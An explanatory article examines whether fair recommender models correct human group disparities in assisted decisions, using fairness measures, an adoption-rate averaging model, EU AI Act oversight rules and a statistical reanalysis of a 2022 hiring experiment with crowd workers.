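# Can a fair recommender correct human bias? Group disparities in decisions made by people with model advice

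## What does it mean for a fair model to correct a person's disparity?

In hiring, lending, bail hearings and medical diagnosis, a person often makes the final decision after seeing a statistical model's recommendation. This is called a human-in-the-loop system, and the model is called the recommender, whether it gives a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a shortlist. People who decide alone sometimes treat groups differently. For example, a recruiter may pick fewer women than men, or a lender may turn down more applicants from one ethnic group than from another. Such a difference, on a stated measure, is called a disparity, or gap. If the recommender has no such gap, its advice might shrink the person's. Correction means the gap is smaller with advice than without it, and removal means the gap is close to zero with advice.

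In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked online crowd workers to act as recruiters and choose four of eight candidates to interview. In one version, a worker reads short biographies of four teachers and four professors, with two women and two men in each group, and has to pick out the teachers. Some workers also see which four biographies a model has marked as teachers, with a reminder that they can ignore the model's choices. Each professor a worker picks takes a place from a teacher. The final four may reflect the worker's own biases, the model's, or a mixture.

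People hope for two things when a recruiter makes decisions with a model's advice. The first is that the recruiter will notice and overrule the model's mistakes, including when it makes more of them for women than for men. The second is that a model without the recruiter's biases will move the recruiter's choices back towards even treatment. Peng and colleagues described both as common assumptions that researchers understood very little about. Correction refers to the second, where the model offsets the person's bias.

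Inspecting the model alone will not show whether it corrects a person's disparity. Computer scientists and economists made this point in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, a US research body. Fair model output need not lead to fair decisions unless the person follows every recommendation, and a model whose output is unfair on some measure need not make things worse than they were when people decided alone.

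### Unaided, model-alone and assisted decisions

Showing that a model corrects a person's disparity requires three sets of decisions: those the person makes without advice (unaided), those the model would make without a person (model-alone), and those the person makes after seeing the model's advice (assisted).

A model can correct a disparity only if people show one without its advice. Peng and colleagues tested six occupations. Without advice, their participants showed a statistically significant gender gap for only two, paralegals and teachers, and both gaps favoured women. For physicians, the unaided gap was two percentage points and not statistically significant, so a gap near zero with advice is not evidence that any model corrected a disparity.

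Without the unaided decisions, agreement can also be mistaken for influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomly chose the bail hearings where a judge would see the output of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. The score leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. Decisions matched the recommendation in about 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so the advice raised agreement by 5.6 points. Correction depends on the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the person follows the model's recommendation instead of deciding as they would have alone. Agreement in the assisted condition overstates this rate because it includes cases where the person would have made the same decision without the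 advice.

Model-alone decisions on the same cases are needed to show whether the advice was fair, because a general description of the model may not hold for those cases. Peng and colleagues wrote that their neural network showed no significant bias in any occupation, but in their own figures for the biographies that participants saw, its gender gap is significant in three of the six occupations. Model-alone decisions also help to show whether the model advised the person or replaced their judgement. If the assisted decisions merely reproduce the model's, the person's disparity has disappeared because they are no longer exercising judgement, and an employer could have had the same result by automating the choice.

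For the comparison to work, the conditions must differ only in the advice. Peng and colleagues barred workers from taking part in more than one condition and used the same slates of candidates throughout. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) had the same 48 non-experts decide parole cases with and without advice, and varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. In Dane County, cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the score.

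Outside the laboratory, a further obstacle is that some outcomes are never observed. Peng and colleagues knew which biographies belonged to teachers, but an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have done in the job. Likewise, when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that randomising the advice partly solves it, because researchers can then measure the difference in error rates between unaided and assisted decisions without knowing either rate. For the model alone, their method gives upper and lower limits on how it compares with the person. In field studies without a design like this, researchers can usually report whom people selected, but not whether they selected the right ones.

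### Four measures of a gap

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and that 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. The groups' base rates are then 40% and 60%. Four invented recommenders assess these candidates. The first is perfect and selects exactly the qualified candidates. The second selects 50 women and 50 men, so it adds ten unqualified women at random to the 40 qualified ones and leaves out ten qualified men at random. The third is not given the candidates' gender and selects qualified people with an unbroken career, who make up 30 of the 40 qualified women and 54 of the 60 qualified men. The fourth flips a coin for each candidate, and the table gives its average result. Gaps are the women's figure minus the men's, in percentage points, so a positive number favours women.

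| Recommender | Women and men selected | Selection-rate gap | Ratio of selection rates | True positive rate gap | Gap between otherwise identical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 and 60 | −20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 50 and 50 | 0 | 1.00 | +17 | +17 |
| Unbroken career | 30 and 54 | −24 | 0.56 | −15 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 and 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The selection-rate gap is the share of women selected minus the share of men selected. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The same gap can correspond to different ratios. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example in which three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview. The rates differ by ten percentage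 points and their ratio is 0.75, below the threshold. Rates of 80% and 90% also differ by ten points, but their ratio is 0.89. The groups in the interview example are so small that inviting one more woman would close the gap, so experiments need many slates before a gap means much.

The true positive rate gap looks only at qualified candidates and compares the share of them selected in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name "equal opportunity" to a gap of zero. Write Y = 1 for a qualified candidate, Ŷ = 1 for a selected one, and A for the group. The condition is then

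Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Their stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so unqualified candidates in both groups must be equally likely to be selected. The equal-numbers recommender violates both conditions. It selects all the qualified women but only 83% of the qualified men, and 17% of the unqualified women but none of the unqualified men.

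The last column asks what would happen to a candidate if nothing in the file changed except the group. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, write the decision as d(x, g), where x stands for everything else in the file and g for the group, and define the disparity at x as

Δ(x) = d(x, 1) − d(x, 0).

They then average it over all files. The unbroken-career recommender scores zero on this measure because it treats a woman and a man with the same file alike. It still fails to recommend a quarter of the qualified women but only a tenth of the qualified men.

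The perfect recommender makes no mistakes, yet it falls short of the four-fifths threshold. Hardt and colleagues argued against requiring equal selection rates because, when base rates differ, the requirement rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly. Their argument depends on the accuracy of the record of who is qualified. If past discrimination shaped that record, a model can match it perfectly and still pass the discrimination on.

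Correcting a gap on one measure can open a gap on another. Suppose a recruiter working without the model selects 36 of the 40 qualified women, 54 of the 60 qualified men and nobody else. The true positive rate is 90% for both groups, and the selection rates differ by 18 points. If the recruiter instead follows every recommendation of the equal-numbers recommender, the selection rates become equal but the true positive rates differ by 17 points. Whether that is a correction or a new disparity depends on the measure chosen beforehand. Neither improving the model nor removing it would always resolve the conflict. As the CCC participants pointed out, the theorems showing that attractive fairness criteria are incompatible apply to any decision process, including one carried out entirely by people.

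Experimenters often avoid the conflict by making the base rates equal. In Peng and colleagues' slates, half of the women and half of the men belong to the right occupation, so a perfect set of four has no gap on any of the measures. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history across women and men and across Black and white defendants, then assigned names and ages at random. Equal base rates make it much easier to attribute a gap to the person deciding, but participants never face the unequal pools that recruiters and judges often work with.

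### What studies mean by a fair model

Some researchers call a model fair because it is group-blind, meaning that it does not use group membership as an input. A model that does is group-aware. The Public Safety Assessment is blind to race and gender, since it uses criminal history and age. Hardt and colleagues discuss the idea that blindness makes a model fair as "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features can stand in for group membership, as career breaks do for gender in the example above. Blindness also applies only to the model's inputs, so a recruiter who makes the final decision and can see the candidate's gender may keep their own gap.

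Others define fairness by the model's output. They may require equal selection rates, called demographic parity in computer science, or equal error rates, in the form of equal opportunity or equalised odds. When the advice is a shortlist or a ranking, "fair" usually means balanced, with women and men in equal numbers or in proportion to the pool. Daish and colleagues use "balanced" differently. They generated recommendations that were balanced with respect to the true outcomes, so that any remaining disparity in the assisted decisions would be easier to trace to the participants.

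A recommender that chooses at random is fair in a weaker sense. On average it has no gap on any measure in the table, but its advice is worthless. Peng and colleagues included one that picked its four candidates at random, and it found about half of the right people. It is still useful as a control, because if random advice shrinks a person's gap as much as accurate advice does, the information in the advice cannot be the reason.

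A result can easily satisfy one of these senses without satisfying another, so "a fair model reduced bias" means little until someone names the measure on which the model was fair and the measure on which the decisions improved.

### Why the law makes the question practical

European law makes it difficult for an employer who distrusts recruiters to let a fair model decide alone. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment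 and credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. After a postponement in July 2026, the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

In many of these decisions, a model's fairness will affect applicants only through what a person does with its advice. A person's nominal signature may not be enough to make the decision a human one. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the SCHUFA case, about a German credit score, in which the EU's Court of Justice looked past the lender's formal power to decide and asked whether the score had in fact been decisive.

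Lawmakers have mostly hoped for the reverse, that the person will correct the machine's bias. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read the Act as relying on people to counteract unfair AI, and concede that this may be a high expectation. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight such policies require.

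One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a model's advice too readily. Article 14 names it, and Laux and Ruschemeier observe that it is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act, although overseers are likely to have others. The opposite bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice too readily, even when the model is more accurate than the person.

Automation bias is the danger when a person uses a biased model. The law's approach to it suits a fair model less well, because a recruiter who follows a fair shortlist without much thought will pass on its fairness, while one who distrusts it will fall back on their own judgement, including its disparity. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount a system's output too heavily. If that output is a fair shortlist, the same measures could weaken the correction.

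## How much of a person's disparity should fair advice remove in theory?

The simplest model treats assisted decisions as an average of what the person and the recommender would each have decided. Suppose that a recruiter working alone selects candidates from group g at rate h_g, and that the model recommends them at rate m_g. The recruiter's adoption rate is a, whatever the model recommends and whichever group the candidate belongs to, and the recruiter decides the remaining cases as before. The assisted selection rate for group g is then

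(1 − a)h_g + a·m_g.

Write H = h₁ − h₂ for the recruiter's gap between two groups and M = m₁ − m₂ for the model's. Subtracting one group's assisted rate from the other's gives

assisted gap = (1 − a)H + aM.

A model with equal selection rates has M = 0, so the remaining gap is (1 − a)H. Fair advice therefore removes a share of the gap equal to the adoption rate, a.

Suppose a recruiter for teaching posts selects 60% of women and 40% of men, and a model recommends 50% of each. If the recruiter adopts half of the recommendations, the women's rate becomes 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55% and the men's 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%, so the gap falls from 20 to 10 percentage points. A stricter model that recommends 10% of each group also halves the gap, with assisted rates of 35% and 25%. But the ratio of the men's rate to the women's is then 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold, compared with 0.82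 under the first model.

*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) shows that the same formula applies whether a person follows the advice outright in a share a of cases or moves every judgement a fraction a of the way towards it. The algebra is also the same if h and m are true positive rates. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses this mixture for sequences of decisions, such as a doctor's successive choices of treatment. It proves that if a person follows advice at random, independently in each period, a designer needs to know only the average adoption rate to find the best advice.

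### Dilution and its cost in accuracy

When a recruiter adopts a fair model's advice in only some decisions, the recruiter's disparity shrinks but doesn't disappear. Even-handed decisions replace some of the biased ones, and the rest stay as biased as they were. The disparity disappears only at a = 1, when the model in effect makes every decision.

Random advice also reduces a disparity. Suppose that half of the candidates in each group are qualified. Working alone, the recruiter selects 90% of the qualified women and 30% of the unqualified women, but only 70% of the qualified men and 10% of the unqualified men, and so judges 80% of each group correctly. The table shows what happens when this recruiter adopts half of the recommendations from each of four invented models. As before, a positive gap favours women. The true positive rate gap equals the selection-rate gap in every row.

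| Advice | Accuracy of the advice | Women and men selected | Gap | Accuracy of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% and 40% | +20 | 80% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 55% and 45% | +10 | 65% |
| Fair model with some errors | 90% | 55% and 45% | +10 | 85% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 55% and 45% | +10 | 90% |
| Model tilted towards men | 90% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 85% |

The coin flip halves the gap, as the perfect model does, but it lowers the recruiter's accuracy by 15 points. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a person who gives the advice a constant weight can never be more accurate on average than the better of the two alone. If the advice is less accurate than the recruiter, following it part of the time narrows the gap but makes the decisions less accurate.

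### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have measured something close to *a*, called the weight of advice. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is the distance they move divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 150, sees 163 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 5/13, or 0.38.

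*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. At that rate, fair advice would cut the recruiter's gap from 20 points to about 12. The weight was 0.32 when experimenters' descriptions suggested the adviser was low quality, 0.37 when they were neutral and 0.48 when they suggested high quality. Even well-regarded advice would leave slightly more than half of the gap. These figures may be too high, since Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

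One of their results suggests a larger correction. When the adviser was described neutrally, participants moved 55% of the way to the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 35% on questions with an objective answer. Judging who will do well in a job seems more like a subjective or uncertain question.

The best support for averaging with algorithmic advice comes from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025). Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had such information, as the formula assumes, although this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

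Adoption at work can be much lower. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time. A recruiter who overrode advice that often would have an adoption rate of at most 0.29, so a fair model would leave at least 14 of the 20 points of disparity.

### Tilting the model the other way

If adoption is partial, only a model with a gap in the opposite direction can bring the assisted gap to zero. Setting the formula to zero gives

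M = −H(1 − a)/a.

For the recruiter who adopts half of the recommendations, M must be −0.20. The model in the last row of the table meets this by recommending 40% of women and 60% of men. By design, it does not recommend a fifth of the qualified women and recommends a fifth of the unqualified men. These mistakes offset the recruiter's, and the final decisions are as accurate as with the fair model that is also right 90% of the time.

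The case for such a model is that designers should judge advice by the decisions it leads to. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes an early version of this argument for a model that either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. The paper trains the model on the accuracy and fairness of the whole system, and argues that the model should pass the person fewer cases from a group they are biased against. It tests the idea only on simulated decision-makers.

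Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a more general reason to adjust advice to the adoption rate. They prove that, at any partial adoption rate, advice that would be optimal if always followed can lead to results arbitrarily worse than the person would get alone. For example, a doctor who follows a recommendation to start an unfamiliar treatment and then goes back to old habits may do worse than one who ignored the advice. Their proof concerns the total return from a sequence of decisions, and they do not study group gaps.

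Ge and colleagues also question whether an adviser has to be fair when judged alone. They constructed a case in which no model can, all at once, have a true positive rate gap of zero, be at least as accurate as the person, and be certain never to widen the person's gap. They conclude that designers may do better to give up the zero-gap requirement. This is weaker support for a tilted model than it may seem, because the conflict arises when accurate decisions themselves favour the group that the person favours. The adviser they have in mind may therefore keep some of the person's gap instead of reversing it.

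The main argument against tilting is that the designer has to know both H, the person's own gap, and a, the share of the advice they adopt. If a model is tilted for a recruiter who favours women by 20 points and adopts half of the advice, that recruiter will favour men by 12 points if they start adopting 80% of it. A colleague with no initial gap who adopts half of the same advice will favour men by 10 points. Such colleagues may be common, because in four of the six occupations Peng and colleagues studied, there was no clear disparity for a tilt to offset.

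The necessary tilt also grows quickly as adoption falls, from 7 points at an adoption rate of 0.75 to 31 points at the average weight of 0.39 and 60 points at 0.25. If the recruiter adopts less than a sixth of the advice, even a model that recommends every man and no woman cannot close the gap.

Ge and colleagues worked out which advice can never increase a person's gap, however selectively the person follows it. For each type of candidate, the model must recommend the disfavoured group at least as often as the person selects it, and the favoured group no more often than the person does. The model's overall gap must also be no larger than the person's, in either direction. In the recruitment example, a fair model meets these conditions if it recommends between 40% and 60% of each group. A model with a 20-point tilt only just meets them. But if the recruiter follows less than half of the advice,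 closing the gap takes a tilt larger than the recruiter's own disparity, so the guarantee no longer holds. With the 31-point tilt, a recruiter who followed all of the advice would end up with a larger gap than before.

Errors in estimating the person's unaided rates weaken the guarantee further. Ge and colleagues show that an error of up to ε in each rate can let the gap grow by as much as 4ε. Errors of five points in the rates could therefore let the gap grow by 20 points, which is as large as the recruiter's whole gap.

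A tilted model would also look bad in an audit. The one in the table recommends women at two-thirds the rate for men, well below the four-fifths threshold. Its owner would have to defend it by pointing to the recruiter's opposite bias.

### Where the averaging model breaks down

The formula assumes that people adopt advice about both groups at the same rate. If they don't, even a fair model can widen the gap. For example, a recruiter selects 60% of women and 40% of men without advice, and the model recommends 70% of each group. If the recruiter adopts half of the advice about women and none of the advice about men, they will select 65% of women and 40% of men, which widens the gap from 20 to 25 percentage points. When Ge and colleagues simulated sentencing with court data from Virginia, advice from a model with equal true positive rates increased the racial gap for 14% of judges.

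The formula also assumes that adoption does not depend on what the model recommends. A recruiter who accepts advice only when it matches their own inclination will never change a decision, so the gap will stay at 20 points. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which participants estimated distances between European capitals. Participants gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. If recruiters do the same, they will tend to reject fair advice where their bias is strongest, and the correction will be smaller than the formula predicts. Tilting the model could make this worse, because advice further from the recruiter's view may lower adoption, and lower adoption calls for a larger tilt.

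It is desirable for a person's reliance on the model to depend somewhat on the case, though. Donahue and colleagues show that a person using a model can be more accurate than either alone only if the person relies on the model more in cases where it is more accurate than they are. This can increase a disparity in errors. In one of their invented examples, with three kinds of case, the average error is 0.68 for the person, 0.44 for the model and 0.40 for the two together. The gap between the kinds of case with the highest and lowest error is 0.80 for the person, 0.83 for the model and 0.84 for the two together.

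The third assumption is that the recruiter decides the remaining cases as before. If even-handed advice makes the recruiter feel free to indulge a preference elsewhere, and the gap in the remaining half doubles to 40 points, the overall gap returns to 20. If the recruiter learns from the advice and the gap in those cases halves, the overall gap falls to 5. Gillis and colleagues model a person who updates their beliefs instead of averaging, and in that model a group-blind prediction can leave the gap unchanged or even widen it.

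Averaging also describes many individual decisions poorly. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies participants declined the advice more often than they compromised. An average weight of 0.39 could mean that every recruiter moves 39% of the way towards the model's advice, or that 39% of recruiters copy the model and the rest ignore it. The average gap is about 12 points in both cases, but in the second, most candidates meet a recruiter who still has the full 20-point gap.

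When a recruiter averages their own scores with the model's and then applies a cut-off, the gap in outcomes need not shrink in proportion to a. Suppose the recruiter scores a woman at 70 and an equally good man at 60, the model scores both at 66, and the cut-off for an interview is 65. If the recruiter moves halfway towards the model, the scores become 68 and 63, and still only the woman gets an interview. If the recruiter moves 90% of the way, both get an interview, so the difference in outcome disappears before adoption is complete. Across many candidates, some of these jumps will cancel out, but how many depends on how close the candidates are to the cut-off.

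## Did an unbiased model remove the gender gap in the 2022 hiring experiment?

If people adopt only part of a fair model's advice, the averaging formula implies that they keep part of their disparity. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, however, participants showed two gender gaps when choosing candidates without advice, and both seemed to vanish when a neural network advised them. A simpler model of similar accuracy appeared to widen one of these gaps and create another. The paper concludes that people working with the network become unbiased, whatever biases they had before. Its results support a weaker conclusion, because the network itself had gaps and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

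### Biographies, slates and participants

The researchers collected 397,907 professional biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using a method from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the person's occupation, so that models and participants had to infer it from the rest. They also masked names but left pronouns such as "she" and "his", so participants could usually tell a candidate's gender.

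Peng and colleagues chose three pairs of occupations that the models often confused: attorneys and paralegals, surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. They made two tasks from each pair, one for identifying each occupation. For each of the six tasks, they built 200 gender-balanced slates of eight biographies, which together included 400 women and 400 men from the correct occupation. An earlier study by largely the same team, *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), also controlled the gender balance of its slates.

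Workers in the United States completed the slates in August and September 2019 for $15 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some had no advice, and others saw recommendations from the neural network, a "bag-of-words" model or a recommender that picked at random. The screen was the same for all three recommenders and showed only their picks, with no explanation or level of confidence.

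The paper gives 1,600 completed slates per condition, but six tasks of 200 slates make 1,200. The lower number matches the total of 38,400 judgements (1,200 slates × eight biographies × four conditions).

### How the two classifiers worked

A bag-of-words model reduces a biography to a list of the words in it, ignoring their order and how often they occur. For each occupation, a logistic regression gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, which is positive if the word makes that occupation more likely. If x_j is 1 when word j appears and 0 when it does not, the estimated probability of the occupation is

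1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here b is a constant and the w's are weights. Training fits them to the known occupations, with a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few words. A word such as "court" adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other words, so anyone with the list of weights can see why the model chose a candidate.

In the neural network, each unit in an intermediate layer applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The network then combines the results into a score for each occupation. The effect of "court" can therefore depend on the words around it, and no single weight shows how much the word mattered. Both models were simple even for 2019, and language models have long since surpassed them.

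For each slate, the researchers marked the four biographies that the model rated most likely to belong to the right occupation. Biases in the training data could affect these choices. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on biographies of this kind, it correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the model correctly identified.

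### Accuracy and adoption

Guessing would have found half of the right people. Unaided participants did little better, finding from 52% for physicians to 61% for surgeons. The table averages the six tasks. Its last column shows how often participants' decisions matched a model's when the model marked the wrong person or left out the right one.

| Advice | Right people found by the model alone | Right people found by participants | Wrong calls that participants matched |
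|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5% | – |
| Random | 50.2% | 56.5% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85.2% | 65.7% | 62% |
| Bag-of-words | 82.8% | 71.5% | 76% |

The network was slightly more accurate than the bag-of-words model, but it helped participants less because they followed it less. The network was 28 points more accurate than participants were without advice, and its advice raised their accuracy by 8 points, which implies an adoption rate of about 0.30. The same calculation for the bag-of-words model gives about 0.55.

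Some matches with a model's wrong predictions are coincidence, since unaided participants misjudged more than 40% of the biographies. With random advice, the share of wrong predictions that participants matched rose from roughly 43% to 62%, so they seem to have adopted about a third of that advice. They followed random advice about as readily as advice from a network that was right 85% of the time. In all six tasks, participants agreed with the bag-of-words model's wrong predictions significantly more often than with the random model's, and the rate reached 81% for surgeons. The network's rate was significantly higher than the random model's only for surgeons.

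### The gaps

The next table gives the gaps in true positive rate that Peng and colleagues reported, in percentage points. A positive number again favours women. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap, here one that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

| Task | Unaided | Network alone | With network | Bag-of-words alone | With bag-of-words | Random alone | With random |
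|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* | +3 | +7 |
| Physician | −2 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 | +2 | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* | −4 | −13* |
| Professor | +2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | +4 | 0 |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | −3 | +3 |

With the network's advice, no task has a significant gender gap. With the bag-of-words model, the paralegal gap grows from 9 to 15 points in women's favour and the surgeon gap from 6 to 16 points in men's favour. The paper describes the network as mitigating human bias and the bag-of-words model as inducing it.

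That description is accurate only if the network was unbiased, but the table marks its gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons as significant. For paralegals, the network favoured women by 11 points, slightly more than the participants did, so unbiased advice cannot explain why the gap shrank there.

Teachers are therefore the only occupation in which unaided participants had a significant gap and the network did not. With the network's advice, the participants' gap fell from 10 points to 2. The other two recommenders had no significant gap for teachers either, so this task tests three fair models. The participants' gap was 7 points with the bag-of-words model and 3 with the random one. Participants adopted about 62% of the bag-of-words model's advice in this task and 24% of the network's, yet their gap shrank least with the bag-of-words model. Averaging predicts a smaller gap with the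 bag-of-words model (about 6 points) than with the network (about 8).

### A gap smaller than the person's and the model's

The paralegal result is stranger, because the gap was only 3 points with the network's advice. Without advice, participants favoured women by 9 points, and the network favoured them by 11, so any average of the two lies between 9 and 11. For surgeons, too, the gap with advice was closer to zero than the participants' own gap or the network's. Peng and colleagues noticed this for surgeons and took it as a sign that the network reduced bias by more than its accuracy could explain.

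Participants could have produced such a result by following the network's advice selectively. Based on the published figures, they would have had to adopt about 42% of its advice on qualified male paralegals but only 18% of its advice on qualified female ones. The paper reports agreement only for all candidates together, so its figures don't show whether this happened.

The bag-of-words results look much more like ordinary averaging. At the adoption rates implied by accuracy in each task, the formula predicts gaps of 17 points for paralegals, 12 for surgeons (in men's favour) and 6 for teachers. The observed gaps were 15, 16 and 7. The model seems to have passed on much of its bias, as expected when people often follow a biased model.

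Chance is the other possible explanation for the paralegal result, and it is hard to rule out with 400 qualified candidates of each gender.

### Are the changes larger than sampling error?

A participant's choice between two similar candidates is partly luck, so a gap would vary if the experiment were repeated. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If participants pick about 60% of the qualified candidates in each group of 400, the standard error of the gap is

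√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The random model provides a check. It has no preference between women and men, yet its measured gaps range from 2 to 4 points, about what this standard error would lead one to expect.

A change in the gap between two conditions is less certain than either gap, because both gaps contain error. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains that the standard error of a difference between two equally precise, independent estimates is √2 times that of each one. Here the standard error of the change is about 4.9 points, so the gap has to change by almost 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

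With the network, the paralegal gap changed by 6 points and the teacher gap by 8, and neither change passes. With the bag-of-words model, the 6-point increase for paralegals does not pass either. The only change that passes, narrowly, is that model's 10-point change for surgeons. Three recommenders and six tasks give 18 changes, and about one should pass by luck. But luck is a less convincing explanation here because the surgeon gap changed in the direction expected from the model's own 16-point gap.

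These calculations are approximate. The true error could be smaller because all conditions used the same biographies, which removes some of the chance variation in how hard candidates were to judge. It could also be larger because one person made all four choices on a slate, so a few participants with strong preferences could affect many choices.

### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "removed"

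Peng and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether advice had changed it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes this as a very common error, in which researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not in another and infer that the conditions differ without comparing them directly.

The paper's strict significance threshold makes it easy to mistake a gap that lost significance for one that was removed. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a gap in participants' decisions must be about 9 points to be marked significant. The paralegal gap without advice barely reaches that size. With random advice, it was 7 points and no longer significant, although most of it remained. The teacher gap also lost significance with advice from the bag-of-words model, which left 7 of the 10 points.

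A gap near zero in the sample may also be larger in reality. For paralegals with the network's advice, the measured gap was 3 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points in men's favour to nearly 10 in women's. That range includes the gap measured without advice.

Regression to the mean is another reason to expect gaps to shrink. Paralegals and teachers stand out because their unaided gaps were the largest of the six, and the largest measurements in a set tend to be partly due to chance. A second group of unaided participants would probably have shown smaller gaps in those two tasks. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn about a similar case in which researchers group neurons by their initial activity and then find that the most active ones have become less active.

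Random advice helps to separate this from the effect of the network's information. It reduced the two gaps by 4.5 points on average, compared with 7 for the network, a difference well within sampling error. The paper notes that random advice seemed to mitigate bias much as the network did, but the surgeon task complicates that comparison. In that task, participants with random advice favoured men by 13 points, more than twice the unaided gap and close to the 16 points that the paper attributes to the bag-of-words model. It is not obvious how advice with no information about the candidates could cause this.

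The results look better for the network when averaged over all six tasks. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.2 points without advice, 4.2 with random advice, 2.3 with the network's advice and 8.3 with the bag-of-words model's. The random model itself, which has no preference, had an average gap of 3.3 points. The decisions made with the network's advice are therefore consistent with the gaps having disappeared, but also with gaps of a few points remaining, and the experiment is too small to distinguish the two.

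A reanalysis could do better by comparing the same biographies across conditions and calculating adoption separately for women and men. Microsoft released the judgements in *Hybrid Hiring* (2022), but no reanalysis or direct replication seems to have appeared. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment among studies with inconsistent findings on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at a Danish agency produced the most even candidate lists when they looked at a model's suggestions before searching for themselves. However, the recruiters decided when to look at the suggestions, so that comparison cannot replace a replication.

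### Did people trust the simpler model because they understood it?

The evidence for a difference in adoption is stronger than the evidence for a difference in gaps. In every task, participants found more of the right people with the bag-of-words model's help than with the network's, even in tasks where the network was more accurate. Peng and colleagues suggest that people came to trust the bag-of-words model, even when it was wrong, because they could form an idea of how it worked. They also suggest that less interpretable advice may make people reflect more on their own choices.

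Participants had little basis for forming such an idea. They saw which four biographies a model had picked, but not which words had influenced it or what type of model it was. The paper cites De-Arteaga and colleagues in support, and they do describe bag-of-words models as useful where interpretability matters. But they also chose the design of their own neural network because it "would be easy to interpret", and they did not test how people respond to either type of model.

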